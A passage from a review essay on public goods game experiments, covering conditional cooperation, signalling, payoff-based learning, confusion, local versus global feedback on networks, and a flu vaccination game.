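Real declines are usually slower, perhaps because players don't fully believe the latest feedback. Fischbacher and Gächter also had their students play ten ordinary rounds, in groups that changed every round, and paid them for guessing what the others would give. A player's guess was roughly a weighted average of their previous guess and what the others had just given. Suppose the two have equal weight and everyone gives 80% of what they expect. If they start by expecting 12.5 tokens, contributions fall from 10 to 9, 8.1 and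 then 7.3.

The students' tables helped predict what they gave in the ordinary rounds, which is good evidence that the tables reflect how they actually behave. In simulations based on these data, contributions declined even when everyone was an imperfect conditional cooperator.

If this is the whole explanation, feedback affects contributions only by changing what players expect from others. Hiding all feedback should then slow the decline in contributions, because players would have no new information to adjust their expectations to. Two feedback screens should also have the same effect if players can work out the same average contribution from each.

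### Giving in order to be seen

Even a selfish player has a reason to give as a signal if some of the people watching are conditional cooperators who will play with them again. This motive should be strongest in fixed groups, early in the game and when contributions are easy to notice. Fischbacher and Gächter reshuffled groups every round to weaken it, but contributions still started well above zero, so signalling can't explain all giving.

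Liu and colleagues attributed the higher contributions with their fuller screen to signalling, and they also checked which players responded to the screen. Before the repeated game, they used the strategy method to sort their 96 students into 51 conditional cooperators, 20 free-riders and 25 others. They predicted that the fuller screen would mainly affect the free-riders, who give nothing in a single game but have a strategic reason to give in a repeated one.

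After adjustment for previous contributions, the fuller screen raised free-riders' contributions by an estimated 0.33 tokens (significant only at the 10% level) and conditional cooperators' by 0.08 (not significant). But the difference is about 0.25 tokens, with a standard error of roughly 0.28, so the data don't show that free-riders responded more. Only eight free-riders saw the simpler screen, and twelve saw the fuller one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra numbers may instead have confused players or given them something to anchor on.

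In *Reciprocity in groups*, Kurzban and DeScioli (2007) varied whether players had to pay to see others' contributions. The 108 participants played in groups of four, with 50 tokens per player, and took turns revising their contributions until the game ended at a random point. On each turn, a player could look up the lowest, median or highest contribution among the other three. Players contributed 24 tokens on average when this information was free and 17 when it cost 2 tokens. Those who had to pay looked on 46% of their turns.

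Players may have given less because they expected fewer people to notice, as signalling implies, or because conditional cooperators who didn't look had no contributions to match. Kurzban and DeScioli expected the fee to weaken both motives, so we can't tell from the drop which one mattered. With four sessions in each condition, the result is also only just significant at the 5% level.

A surprise restart gives signallers a new reason to contribute. Fischbacher and Gächter cite a 1988 experiment by James Andreoni in which contributions recovered after a restart. If contributions had declined only because players learned that keeping their tokens pays more, players should have gone on keeping them. The recovery is therefore evidence against learning as the only cause, but it could come from signalling or from conditional cooperators who hope that others will also start afresh. The abstract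 of a University of Trento talk, *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, offers a third explanation, that self-interested players are mistaken about the game's payoffs.

### Copying whoever earns most

The player who contributes least in a group always earns the most, so anyone who copies the group's highest earner will contribute as little as that player did. Showing players each other's earnings makes this copying easier.

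Imitation would explain why players in Nikiforakis's experiment gave less when they saw earnings instead of contributions, even though they could calculate one from the other. Conditional cooperators who fully understood the game would respond the same way to both kinds of feedback. Imitation also fits Fiala and Suetens's estimate that showing each member's earnings lowers contributions.

But most players can't be copying the top earner most of the time. If they were, contributions in a group with one complete free-rider would collapse in the next round, whereas they typically take many rounds to decline. In Kurzban and DeScioli's experiment, players' choices of which contributions to look at don't suggest much of this copying either. A player who wanted to copy the most profitable example should look at the lowest contribution. When looking was free, players chose it 35% of the time, about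 as often as if they had picked at random. Across both conditions, free-riders looked at the highest contribution 53% of the time, perhaps to see how much they could expect to earn, and players who matched others' contributions looked at the median 50% of the time.

Some evidence from outside these games suggests that people like to learn from successful others. *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* found that participants preferred to observe high-performing partners, and that those with this preference relied more on copying. In that task, unlike in a public goods game, a good choice for one person didn't come at the expense of the others.

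### Learning from one's own earnings

A player can also learn to free-ride without paying attention to the others. An article on PsyPost describes a simple rule in which players keep changing their contribution in the same direction if their earnings rose after the last change, and reverse direction if their earnings fell. This rule helped explain players' decisions in all three versions of the game that the researchers compared. A rule in which players cared about how much the others earned didn't explain decisions in any of the versions.

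This kind of learning is hard because a player's earnings also depend on what everyone else contributes. Suppose you raise your contribution from 10 to 15 tokens. With a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.4, this alone lowers your earnings by 3 tokens. But if the other three players happen to give a total of 8 more tokens, you gain 3.2, so your earnings rise by 0.2 and you would conclude that giving more was a good idea.

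Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, measure how much of a player's possible range of earnings is under that player's own control. With $N$ players and an MPCR of $m$ below 1, this share is

$$i = \frac{1-m}{(1-m) + m(N-1)}.$$

The numerator is what a player loses by contributing their whole endowment, and $m(N-1)$ is the most that the others can add to that player's earnings, both as fractions of the endowment. In the standard game with four players and an MPCR of 0.4, a player's own choice determines a third of the range of their possible earnings. With twelve players and the same MPCR, the share is 12%. If players learn from their own earnings, contributions should fall faster when this share is larger.

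To test this without social motives, Burton-Chellew and West used a black box, a control experiment in which people play a public goods game without knowing it. They told 216 participants in Oxford that a virtual box would take in their coins and return an uncertain number. The part of the output that seemed random came from other participants' coins. When asked afterwards what the experiment was about, at most five people mentioned anything social, and most wrote that it was about risk, gambling or investing.

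Participants were deliberately kept confused at the start and had nobody to reward, punish or impress. Even so, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds in groups of three with a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of 0.4, where players controlled 43% of the range of their own possible payoffs. Contributions ended at just over 50% when players controlled only 11% or 12% of that range, because the MPCR was 0.8 or the group had twelve members.

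Those players may have needed more time. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) repeated the two difficult versions with computer players that gave random amounts. After 16 rounds, people still gave between 9 and 10 of their 20 coins, but after 40 rounds they gave about 6 with the high MPCR and 5 in the large group. The computer players gave randomly throughout, so people can learn to give less without watching others become less generous.

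Burton-Chellew and West collected 237 published games with 17,940 participants, in which contributions began at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster in smaller groups and when the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was lower. Players' control over their earnings mattered less when they could see what their groupmates earned, as one would expect if people can learn from others' earnings instead of their own.

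Their formula could also explain why Pereda and colleagues found almost the same slow decline in groups of 100 and 1,000. The larger group had a lower MPCR, so players controlled 8% of their range in the groups of 100 and 9% in the group of 1,000. Learners should therefore have found both games about equally hard, and much harder than a standard four-player game. But the volunteers also played only one round a day and didn't know when the game would end, either of which could have slowed the decline.

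The black box shows how contributions would change if every player were confused, but I don't think it shows that players in ordinary games are confused. In earlier work that Burton-Chellew and West describe, contributions started at 40–50% and fell to about 15% over 16 rounds in both the black box and the ordinary game. Two different causes could produce similar curves, so a stronger test would change the information players get in an ordinary game.

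### Separating earnings from contributions

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, ran such a test with 616 participants at the University of Lausanne. Participants played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received 20 units per round, and each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every group member. Depending on the group, players saw the members' contributions, their own earnings, both or neither. The feedback about contributions was either a list or the group average, depending on the year of the experiment.

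| Feedback after each round | Number of groups | Average decline per round | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.0 points | 24% |
| Contributions only | 53 | 1.9 points | 36% |
| Own earnings only | 40 | 3.6 points | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 points | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49% of players' endowment to 18% when players saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only contributions.

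The comparison between the second and fourth rows is the most informative. Players who saw contributions could have calculated their own earnings, so showing the earnings as well gave them no new information. Doing so still made contributions fall 1.5 percentage points faster per round (p = 0.007). Conditional cooperators who understood the game would have had no reason to react to the extra number. *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation* (Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea, 2017) likewise found, in a more competitive setting, that information about people's own payoffs reduced cooperation in the long run.

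The evidence is too imprecise to support Burton-Chellew and Guérin's conclusion that information about others' contributions had a negligible effect. Contributions fell 0.9 points faster per round with this information than with no feedback, which adds up to 7 points by the ninth round. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a decline 2.2 points faster per round to one 0.5 points slower. An effect as large as that of earnings is well within this interval. The comparison is imprecise partly because only 21 groups played without feedback.

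The result rules out a version of conditional cooperation in which everyone understands the game and players give less only because others contribute less than they expected. But seeing their earnings each round may have reminded players of money without teaching them anything. Fiala and Suetens's regression doesn't resolve this, since it found no clear difference between studies that showed players their own earnings and the few that didn't.

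Burton-Chellew and Guérin also tested for confusion directly. Before the repeated game, every participant played one round with three computer players that gave random amounts. The experimenters told participants that their decision would have no financial consequences for anyone else, so giving would only lose them money. Even so, 82% gave something, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. Contributions in the first round with real people were only about 6 percentage points higher.

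After the repeated game, participants played another round with computers. Contributions had fallen in every condition, to between 27% and 35%, with the largest drop among those who had seen their own earnings. Conditional cooperators who had only become disappointed with other people would have had no reason to change how they treated the computers.

The participants then answered a question about how to maximise earnings in a single round. Only 25% knew that the best contribution doesn't depend on what the others give. Some of the rest may have misread the question, since a player's earnings do depend on the others. But 86% of those who got it wrong had given something to the computers in the first test, compared with 69% of those who got it right. The gap suggests that confusion matters, but the high rate of giving among those who answered correctly is evidence against this particular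 misunderstanding explaining most giving.

When asked about their motives, 54% of players said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 6% wanted to earn more than the others. Another 28% wanted to avoid unequal outcomes and 12% wanted the group to earn as much as possible, so by this measure two in five players had some concern for others.

### Can confusion explain the giving?

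If people give because they don't realise that keeping tokens earns them more, telling them so should stop them giving. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested this with 93 students in Munich, who played in groups of three with an MPCR of 0.5. About half read an extra paragraph explaining why giving nothing maximises a player's own income whatever the others do. The paragraph also stated that the group earns most if everyone gives everything.

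Students who read this still gave 7.5 of their 20 tokens in the ten-round game, compared with 9.1 for those who didn't. Some of this giving could be signalling, because the groups were fixed. But they still gave 8.0 tokens in the single game with the strategy method, compared with 9.2 for students with standard instructions. The strategy method classified 67% of them as conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of those with standard instructions. None of these differences is statistically significant.

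This is the best evidence that many people give despite having been told what it costs them, but it is weaker evidence that confusion makes no difference. Contributions were lower after the explanation in both games, and Granulo and colleagues calculate that, without further adjustments, they could reliably detect only a drop of about 3.4 tokens or more in the repeated game. Students who received the explanation got 81% of the comprehension questions right, not significantly more than the 75% for the others, so some of them may still have been confused.

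Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) returned to the comparison between people and computers in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before they could start. They gave more to people than to computers, and the mix of types also differed. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences play a crucial role, and suggest that people who give to computers may be following social norms.

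Two published letters disputed this. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that in one of the two experiments, 74% of participants passed the quiz but then wrongly answered a question about whether the best contribution depends on what others contribute. Passing a quiz may require only the right arithmetic for one example. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with a less thorough quiz, and that participants still gave substantial amounts to computers.

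In *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues argue that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for designing experiments, but it doesn't show how much of the giving in existing experiments came from confusion.

The critics have to explain why people give more to other people than to computers, and why many keep giving after reading that it will cost them money. But those who think players understand the game have trouble explaining experiments where the MPCR is above 1, which makes giving everything best for both the player and the group. Burton-Chellew and West found ten such experiments, in which the 255 participants began by giving only 66% of their endowment on average, and neither selfishness nor generosity explains why they held back the rest.

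Perhaps both sides are right about different players, or about the same players at different times. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) had 134 participants fill in a strategy table before each of ten rounds, with a new partner each time. In the two-player game, the first player could send the second 0, 50 or 100 tokens, which the experimenters tripled. The second player then chose how much to send back on the same terms.

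At the start, 67% of participants were conditional cooperators and 22% always sent nothing back. Only 30% of those who began by exactly matching their partner still usually did so in the last five rounds, while 77% of those who began by sending nothing back still usually sent nothing. Many who began by matching switched to sending nothing back, and hardly anyone switched the other way.

Participants must have changed how they responded to generosity itself, because the table already specifies a response to each choice the partner might make. A conditional cooperator who only came to expect less from others should leave the table alone and end up using its lower entries more often. Misunderstanding seems less likely here than in the usual game, since the second mover gets nothing back for giving tokens away. Participants may have learned to care more about their earnings, or become resentful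 after meeting selfish partners.

Andreozzi and colleagues also showed half of their participants how a partner had filled in the whole table whenever that partner moved second, but this made no detectable difference. Knowing what others would have done in different circumstances may matter less than seeing what they did or what it earned them.

I think learning from earnings explains a good part of how fast contributions fall, and conditional cooperation explains much of why informed people give at all. The evidence for signalling and for copying high earners is weaker, because most of it also fits one of the other explanations.

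### What this means for local and global feedback

If players cooperate conditionally, the scope of feedback may change the spread of contributions more than their average. Suppose half of a population lives in neighbourhoods where everyone gives 16 tokens, and the other half in neighbourhoods where everyone gives 4. If players give 80% of the average they see, local feedback leads to contributions of 12.8 and 3.2, while global feedback shows everyone an average of 10 and leads them all to give 8. The average contribution is 8 in both cases, but global feedback removes the difference between neighbourhoods.

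This result depends on players responding in proportion to what they see. Suppose they give 16 tokens if the average they see is at least 12, and nothing otherwise. Under local feedback, the generous neighbourhoods keep giving, but under global feedback everyone sees an average of 10 and stops. If the threshold is 8, everyone gives 16 under global feedback, while the less generous neighbourhoods give nothing under local feedback. So conditional cooperation doesn't favour one scope in general. Who sees whom also matters, because a generous person with many neighbours has more influence under local feedback.

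The effect of signalling is easier to predict when players benefit only from their neighbours' contributions. Suppose 500 people each have five neighbours and give the average contribution they see. If you give one more token under local feedback, the average each neighbour sees rises by a fifth of a token, so the five together give one more token. Under global feedback, your extra token raises the average everyone sees by about 0.002 tokens, so your five neighbours together give only 0.01 tokens more. Selfish players therefore have much less reason to give under global feedback.

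If players copy the highest earner and everyone shares one pool, global feedback should make contributions fall faster because it makes free-riders easier to find. When 10% of players give nothing, someone who sees three others at random has a 27% chance of seeing a free-rider, and someone who sees 50 others is almost certain to. But if groups have separate pools, global feedback could have the opposite effect. In the standard game, each player earns 32 tokens if everyone in the group gives everything and 20 if no one gives anything. A player who compares group averages would therefore copy the generous group, but one who looks for the highest individual earner might still find a lone free-rider who earned 44 because the rest of the group gave everything.

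If players learn only from their own earnings, the size of the pool should affect their contributions, because a larger pool makes it harder to see what their own contribution does. Whether they see the choices of their neighbours or of the whole population should make no difference. An experimenter could test this by changing only whose choices players see, while keeping the pool and the feedback about their own earnings the same. If contributions changed, learning from their own earnings couldn't be the reason.

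## How far does cooperation spread when players see only their neighbours?

In experiments on networks, the links between players usually determine both whose contributions a player benefits from and whose contributions the player sees. Most of these experiments don't change whose choices players see while keeping the pool the same. If the results differ from those of a game where everybody plays with everybody, either the local pool or the local feedback could be responsible.

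### A separate pool for every neighbourhood

The clearest example comes from Suri and Watts, in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*. Their game had 24 players, each with five neighbours and 10 points per round. If player $i$ gives $g_i$ points and $N_i$ is the set of $i$'s neighbours, the player earns

$$\pi_i = 10 - g_i + 0.4\,\Big(g_i + \sum_{j \in N_i} g_j\Big).$$

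Each point given returned 0.4 points to the giver and to each of the five neighbours, and nothing to the other 18 players. After each round, players saw their own total earnings and what each neighbour had given, but nothing about the other 18.

The pools overlap. If Ben is linked to both Ann and Cara, but they aren't linked to each other, Ben benefits from both of them while they get nothing from each other. Cara's generosity can benefit Ann only if it makes Ben more generous.

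In *Freedom of choice adds value to public goods*, every player is the centre of one pool and also belongs to each neighbour's pool. A player with four neighbours takes part in five pools, which include some of the neighbours' own neighbours. Feedback about direct neighbours alone would therefore leave out people who affect the player's earnings.

Experimenters often compare fixed neighbours with neighbours who change every round, as in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010). Each student in a group of 16 played with four others and learned nothing about the remaining 11. Reshuffling the neighbours changes how long relationships last, but players still see only four people at a time, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of seeing more of the group.

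Suri and Watts gave every player five neighbours in every game and varied how the players were linked. One network consisted of four separate groups of six, with everyone in a group linked to everyone else in it. At the other extreme, links were random and only 9% of the possible pairs among a player's neighbours were linked, with three other networks in between. Tight groups might help conditional cooperators encourage one another, while cooperation might spread further through longer chains of links.

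In 23 games with only human players, average contributions declined in much the same way on all five networks, and the differences weren't significant in any round (the smallest p-value was 0.17). But with only three to eight games per network, the study could have missed a modest difference. The players also came from a single panel of 152 people, some of whom played up to 40 times, although Suri and Watts found no sign that experienced players gave more or less than others.

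Larger networks haven't done much better at sustaining cooperation. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) analyses an experiment in which 625 people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid for 52 rounds. Cooperation fell from about 60% to 35%. The paper also cites a review which concludes that fixed networks don't support cooperation and that people ignore what their neighbours earn. The second finding is further evidence against the idea that players copy high earners.

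*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) describes two exceptions. In these experiments, people were arranged in a ring, and cooperation remained stable when the return from cooperating was at least as large as the number of neighbours. So a fixed network may help when the return from cooperating is high enough and each player has few neighbours, but the network alone isn't enough to sustain cooperation.

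### Planted givers and free-riders

To find out why the shape of the network made so little difference, Suri and Watts ran another 30 games in which computer programs replaced four of the 24 players and gave either all 10 points or nothing in every round. Nearly every human had exactly one of these programs as a neighbour, and they did not tell participants that some neighbours might not be human. Because the experimenters fixed the programs' contributions in advance, any human response to them must have come from the feedback or from the earnings that came with it.

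People gave more when the planted players gave everything and less when they gave nothing. Two linked players with the same planted neighbour gave more similar amounts than two unlinked players, so tight groups made people behave alike. But people matched low givers as readily as high givers, so a tight group can settle on free-riding as easily as on cooperation. The two tendencies cancelled out on average, which explains the earlier result.

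For each extra point the planted givers contributed, the 20 humans together gave 0.8 to 1.4 extra points, depending on the network. An organisation that paid a few people to contribute could therefore gain about as much in extra contributions as it spent.

In 20 more games, the four planted givers sat in two adjacent pairs. Some humans had two of them as neighbours, while others were two steps away and could be influenced by them only through another human. Players two steps away gave slightly less than players in the same positions in the all-human games, although they should have given more if cooperation were contagious.

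Players next to two planted givers gave more than players next to none, but less than players next to one. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity tempts people to free-ride. If so, adjacent pairs of planted givers had less influence to pass on than two givers should have had. The explanation is plausible, but the games being compared were run in different weeks.

These games rule out a strong cascade, but a weak one would be hard to detect. Suppose players normally give 5 points and raise their contribution by half of any increase in their neighbours' average. If two of a player's five neighbours are planted givers who contribute 10 points each, that average rises by 2 points and the player gives 1 point more. For someone two steps away with two such players among five neighbours, the average rises by 0.4 points, so they give 0.2 points more. Even if this increase doubled over further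 rounds, it could easily go undetected in 20 games. Cooperation may well spread beyond direct neighbours, but it fades too quickly to matter much.

### Does generosity travel three steps?

Fowler and Christakis (2009), in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They reanalysed an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which 240 people played in groups of four, with 20 units each and a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.4. The groups changed after each of the six rounds so that nobody met the same person twice. Players saw what each of their group members had given. In one version of the game, they could then pay to punish each other.

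Suppose Ann plays with Ben in round one, Ben with Cara in round two, and Cara with Dev in round three. Ben sees Ann's contribution before choosing his own in round two, Cara sees Ben's before choosing hers in round three, and Dev sees Cara's before round four. Ann may therefore influence Dev, three steps away, without ever meeting him. Fowler and Christakis estimated how much more people gave for each extra unit from someone at each distance:

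| Distance | Ordinary game | Game with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Two steps | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Three steps | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.06 |
| Four steps | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |

The claim about three steps therefore depends entirely on the game with punishment. In the ordinary public goods game, the evidence stops at two.

Fowler and Christakis add up the significant effects over all rounds and calculate that one extra unit given in round one of the ordinary game leads other people to give 3 more units. The three members of the same group give 1.8 of these, and nine people two steps away give the other 1.2. Giving one unit less would have the opposite effect, because people responded about equally to low and high contributions. Suri and Watts found the same symmetry, so the two papers differ only about effects beyond direct contact.

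Some of the disagreement probably comes from whether players are regrouped each round. If Ben becomes more generous after playing with Ann and the groups then change, he will be more generous to three different people in every later round. On a fixed network he would face the same five neighbours each time, and the less generous ones would keep making him less generous. Cooperation could thus spread further among strangers who keep mixing than among fixed neighbours.

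Suri and Watts object that distance in the regrouped experiment doesn't have its usual meaning, because the same people reappear each round with different partners. A link therefore partly connects a person to their own past behaviour. In their view, the reanalysis shows high contributions persisting over time rather than one person's generosity spreading along a chain of fixed links.

The three-step effect is also suspiciously large. If each person in the chain contributes 0.18 units more for each extra unit from the person before, Ann's extra unit should raise Dev's contribution by $0.18^3$, or about 0.006 units, but the estimate is ten times as large. At two steps, the same calculation for the ordinary game gives 0.036 units, which is within the estimate's 95% confidence interval (0.03 to 0.10).

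A single chain of copying cannot account for most of the three-step effect. Each session had only 24 players, and by the end each had met 18 of the other 23, so influence could spread by many other routes. Players in some sessions may also have been more generous throughout, which would make contributions within a session similar even between people who had no influence on each other. Fowler and Christakis adjusted for each player's own earlier contribution, which removes part of this problem. They also repeated the analysis adjusting for all lasting differences between individuals, but they describe the result only for direct contact.

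The direct effect is therefore well supported, and a weaker effect at two steps is plausible when people keep changing groups. There is little evidence for an effect at three steps.

### Giving to everyone under the eyes of two neighbours

In most of the games so far, players couldn't reward or punish individual people. A player who stops contributing because one neighbour free-rides also hurts the neighbours who contribute. *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a few personal relationships could solve this problem in a much larger group.

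Their first experiment had 646 participants in groups of 17 to 60, averaging 39. In each of 20 rounds, players received 20 units and chose how much to put into a pool shared by the group. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally, so in a group of 39 each unit returned only about 0.05 units to the giver. Then each player played a prisoner's dilemma with each of two fixed neighbours. A player could pay 6 units to give a neighbour 18, or do nothing, and could treat the two neighbours differently.

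Players in the treatment condition saw how much each neighbour had given to the pool before deciding how to treat them, while players in the control condition did not. The whole group shared the pool, but nobody in either condition learned the group's total or average contribution, so any feedback about contributions was local.

Players in the treatment condition gave 5.7 units more on average, more than a quarter of the endowment. Contributions fell by about 0.35 units per round in the control condition and by 0.05 in the treatment condition, where the decline was not statistically significant.

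The pairwise games suggest how this happened. Players helped their neighbours about equally often in the two conditions, but in the treatment condition they were choosier about whom to help. They were 17.5 percentage points more likely to help a neighbour who had given at least as much to the pool as they had than one who had given less. They enforced contributions mainly by withholding help. Compared with the control condition, they helped low contributors 20 percentage points less often but didn't help high contributors significantly more often.

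Low contributors gave about 2 units more in the next round when both neighbours refused to help them, but a refusal from just one neighbour made no difference. High contributors were less likely to cut their contributions when their neighbours helped them.

These responses can make giving worthwhile even for a selfish player. Suppose you gave 4 units less than each neighbour. Matching them would cost you about 3.8 units, after subtracting your small share of the pool's return. If doing so made each neighbour 17.5 percentage points more likely to give you 18 units, you would receive 6.3 more units on average. The pool's size hardly affects this calculation, because the reward comes from the neighbours.

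But this experiment can't separate the effect of being able to reciprocate from the effect of the feedback itself. Players in the treatment condition saw two people's contributions and players in the control condition saw none, so conditional cooperation alone might explain part of the difference. Hauser and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 1,000 participants and only one pairwise game per player, in which everyone saw one other person's contribution each round. In the treatment condition this person was their partner in the pairwise game, and in the control condition it was a random player whom they couldn't reward or refuse.

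Contributions were 1.5 units higher in the treatment condition (p = 0.005). They again stayed stable there and declined in the control condition. Since everyone saw one contribution, the amount of information can't explain the gap. But only players in the treatment condition could act on what they saw and knew that their partner could do the same, which is what targeted reciprocity means. The effect was about a quarter as large as in the first experiment. Having one partner instead of two and removing the difference in information might each explain some of the drop, but the experiments differed in too many ways to tell.

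The second experiment is less convincing as evidence about very large groups. Pereda and colleagues point out that Hauser and colleagues recruited the players in groups of four and told each about only one other player, so no player really experienced a group of 1,000. That criticism doesn't affect the comparison between the conditions. In the first experiment, where group size actually varied, larger groups contributed about as much as smaller ones, although there were too few groups to be sure.

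Local feedback can therefore support a global public good when people can reward or refuse to help the individual neighbours they observe. For example, a town could tell households how much energy each of their neighbours has saved. If Hauser and colleagues are right, this would work best where neighbours also depend on one another for favours.

### Local pools and feedback about everyone

In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2025) studied local public goods rather than local feedback. They varied which pools players could pay into, but told everyone what the whole group had done. They recruited 1,401 people online and collected data from 171 complete groups of six, each divided into two local groups of three.

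In each of 20 rounds, each player had one coin to keep, invest in a global pool or invest in a local pool. The global pool paid 2 coins to each of the six players if at least four of them invested, and a local pool paid 2 coins to each of its three members if at least two coins went into it. Because of these thresholds, an investment pays off only if enough other people invest too, unlike in the linear game. After every round, players learned how many coins had gone into each pool and how many players had kept theirs.

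| | Global pool only | Global and local pools |
|---|---|---|
| Invested in the global pool | 68.1% | 44.7% |
| Invested in the local pool | – | 26.9% |
| Kept the coin | 31.9% | 28.4% |
| Global threshold reached | 71.4% | 43.2% |

Adding the local pools drew investment away from the global pool without making people significantly more or less selfish. Average earnings over the game fell slightly, from 34.6 to 32.4 coins per player, because groups failed to coordinate. With better coordination, the local pools could have made everyone richer. Six players earn a total of 18 coins in a round if four invest globally and two members of the same local group invest locally, compared with at most 14 with only a global pool. Raising the global payoff to 2.5 coins brought global investment back up to 60.7%.

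Cooperation became more local in this experiment even though no player saw less of the group. If people in a real community give mostly to local causes, telling them more about national needs may not change much, because they may prefer the local causes or expect them to be easier to achieve.

In the reverse arrangement, each group has its own pool and its members see how other groups are doing. Janssen, Lee and Sundaram tested this with 900 students at Arizona State University in *Stimulating Contributions to Public Goods through Information Feedback* (2016). Participants contributed by logging in to a website at particular times over five days and clicking on virtual actions such as carpooling, rather than by giving money. Each action earned points, and every member was paid according to the group's average.

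Some groups of five saw a leaderboard that ranked them against 19 other groups but didn't affect their pay. They scored 516 points per person out of a possible 1,250, compared with 464 in groups of five without a leaderboard, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09, one-tailed test). Groups of 20 scored about the same with a leaderboard comparing four subgroups (525 points per person) as without one (532).

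Janssen and colleagues then combined all the groups in a regression that adjusted for group size, the previous day's scores and other factors, and found a significant benefit from the leaderboard. They put it at around 5%, but the coefficient of about 8 points per person per day is nearer 8% of the daily average of roughly 100. This was one of five regressions, however, and none of the planned comparisons between conditions had found an effect. They also cite a 2007 laboratory experiment in which comparisons with other groups raised contributions at first, but not for long. Feedback about other people's pools may raise cooperation slightly, but so far there is little reason to expect a larger effect.

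### Changing only what players see

A few experiments come closer to the ideal test. *Resource sharing in technologically defined social networks* describes a game on fixed networks in which some players also saw their neighbours' wealth or number of links. The experiment varied how much players knew about their neighbours, but no player saw the wider network.

Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz (2010), in *An experimental analysis of team production in networks*, studied a standard linear team production game in which the links between players carried only information. In one network, everyone could see everyone else. In the others (a line, a circle and a star), players could see only those they were linked to. Contributions to the public good differed significantly between the networks, and players acted as conditional cooperators towards the people they could see.

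Of the three networks with limited feedback, the star was the most efficient. In a star, the central player sees everyone, while the others see only the central player. A star has as many links as a line and one fewer than a circle, so the number of links can't explain its advantage. Having one player whom everyone sees may matter more.

*The friendship paradox* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of local and global feedback on the same network, although its game wasn't a public goods game. The paradox is that people's friends have more friends than the average person, because someone with many links is a friend of many people. In one of the paper's networks, 20 players had an average of two links each, but a player at the end of a randomly chosen link had 2.5 on average.

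The 320 participants chose numbers between 0 and 30. Each earned most by choosing the midpoint between the average choice of the other 19 players and a personal target. The target was 0 for players with one link and rose by 10 with each extra link, so players with more links had reason to choose higher numbers. Half of the participants saw only their neighbours' previous choices, and the other half saw everyone's. All participants had a calculator and a map of the network, and knew how everyone's earnings worked.

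Players who saw only their neighbours chose numbers 1.3 to 1.8 higher in the first ten rounds, depending on how many links they had. They treated their neighbours as typical of the group. On average, their choices were 0.1 below the best response to their neighbours' average but 1.1 above the best response to the true average. Their choices also varied more from player to player, because different neighbourhoods gave them different impressions of the group.

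This mistake usually lost them 1 to 2 of a possible 30 points per round, and they didn't learn to avoid it in 30 rounds. Half of them spent ten rounds in a different position in the network, which made no lasting difference. Each condition had only eight sessions, and Charness and colleagues used one-tailed tests, but the gap appeared for players with any number of links and in all three phases of the experiment.

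In a linear public goods game, nobody earns more by matching the average, so these numbers don't measure how much contributions would change. But a conditional cooperator also has to judge what others typically give. If well-connected people give more than average, local feedback should make the whole group look more generous than it is and raise contributions. If they give less, contributions should fall. Suri and Watts couldn't have seen either effect, because everyone on their networks had five neighbours.

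The bias also depends on what players know about the network. In an earlier experiment with nine players on a symmetrical network, Charness and colleagues found little sign of the bias when players had a map of the network, which hardly anyone has outside the laboratory. The bias appeared when players knew neither the network nor other people's payoffs.

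## Do people vaccinate less after seeing others vaccinate?

Self-interested players should vaccinate less after learning that many others vaccinated, if they expect others to do the same again. In a repeated vaccination game with feedback about the whole group, players did vaccinate less after rounds when many others had, but the drop was much smaller than self-interest alone would produce.

### A flu game with 24 seasons

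Ibuka and colleagues ran this game with 269 students at Rutgers University, who played in 29 fixed groups of 8 to 10 people. Each of the 24 rounds represented a flu season, and immunity didn't carry over to the next. Students started with 2,000 points, worth $10, and lost points whenever they bought the vaccine or caught the flu.

Students were randomly assigned to play as a young or an elderly person. Unvaccinated young players lost 100 points if they caught the flu, while unvaccinated elderly players lost 150 if it was mild and 400 if it was severe. Players gave up 20 or 60 points to get vaccinated, and the infection risk was high or low. These conditions and the severity of the flu changed every three rounds. The vaccine roughly halved the risk of infection and halved the points lost to it.

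After each round, students learned how many members of their group had vaccinated and how many vaccinated and unvaccinated members had caught the flu. They also had a table showing how the risk fell as more of the group vaccinated. For a young player facing a high risk and a cheap vaccine, two rows of that table give these expected losses:

| Share of the group vaccinated | Risk without vaccine | Expected loss without vaccine | Risk with vaccine | Expected loss with vaccine |
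|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 70 points | 35% | 20 + 17.5 = 37.5 points |
| 70% | 10% | 10 points | 5% | 20 + 2.5 = 22.5 points |

The vaccine saves the player 32.5 points on average at 60% coverage, but at 70% it costs 12.5 points more than it saves.

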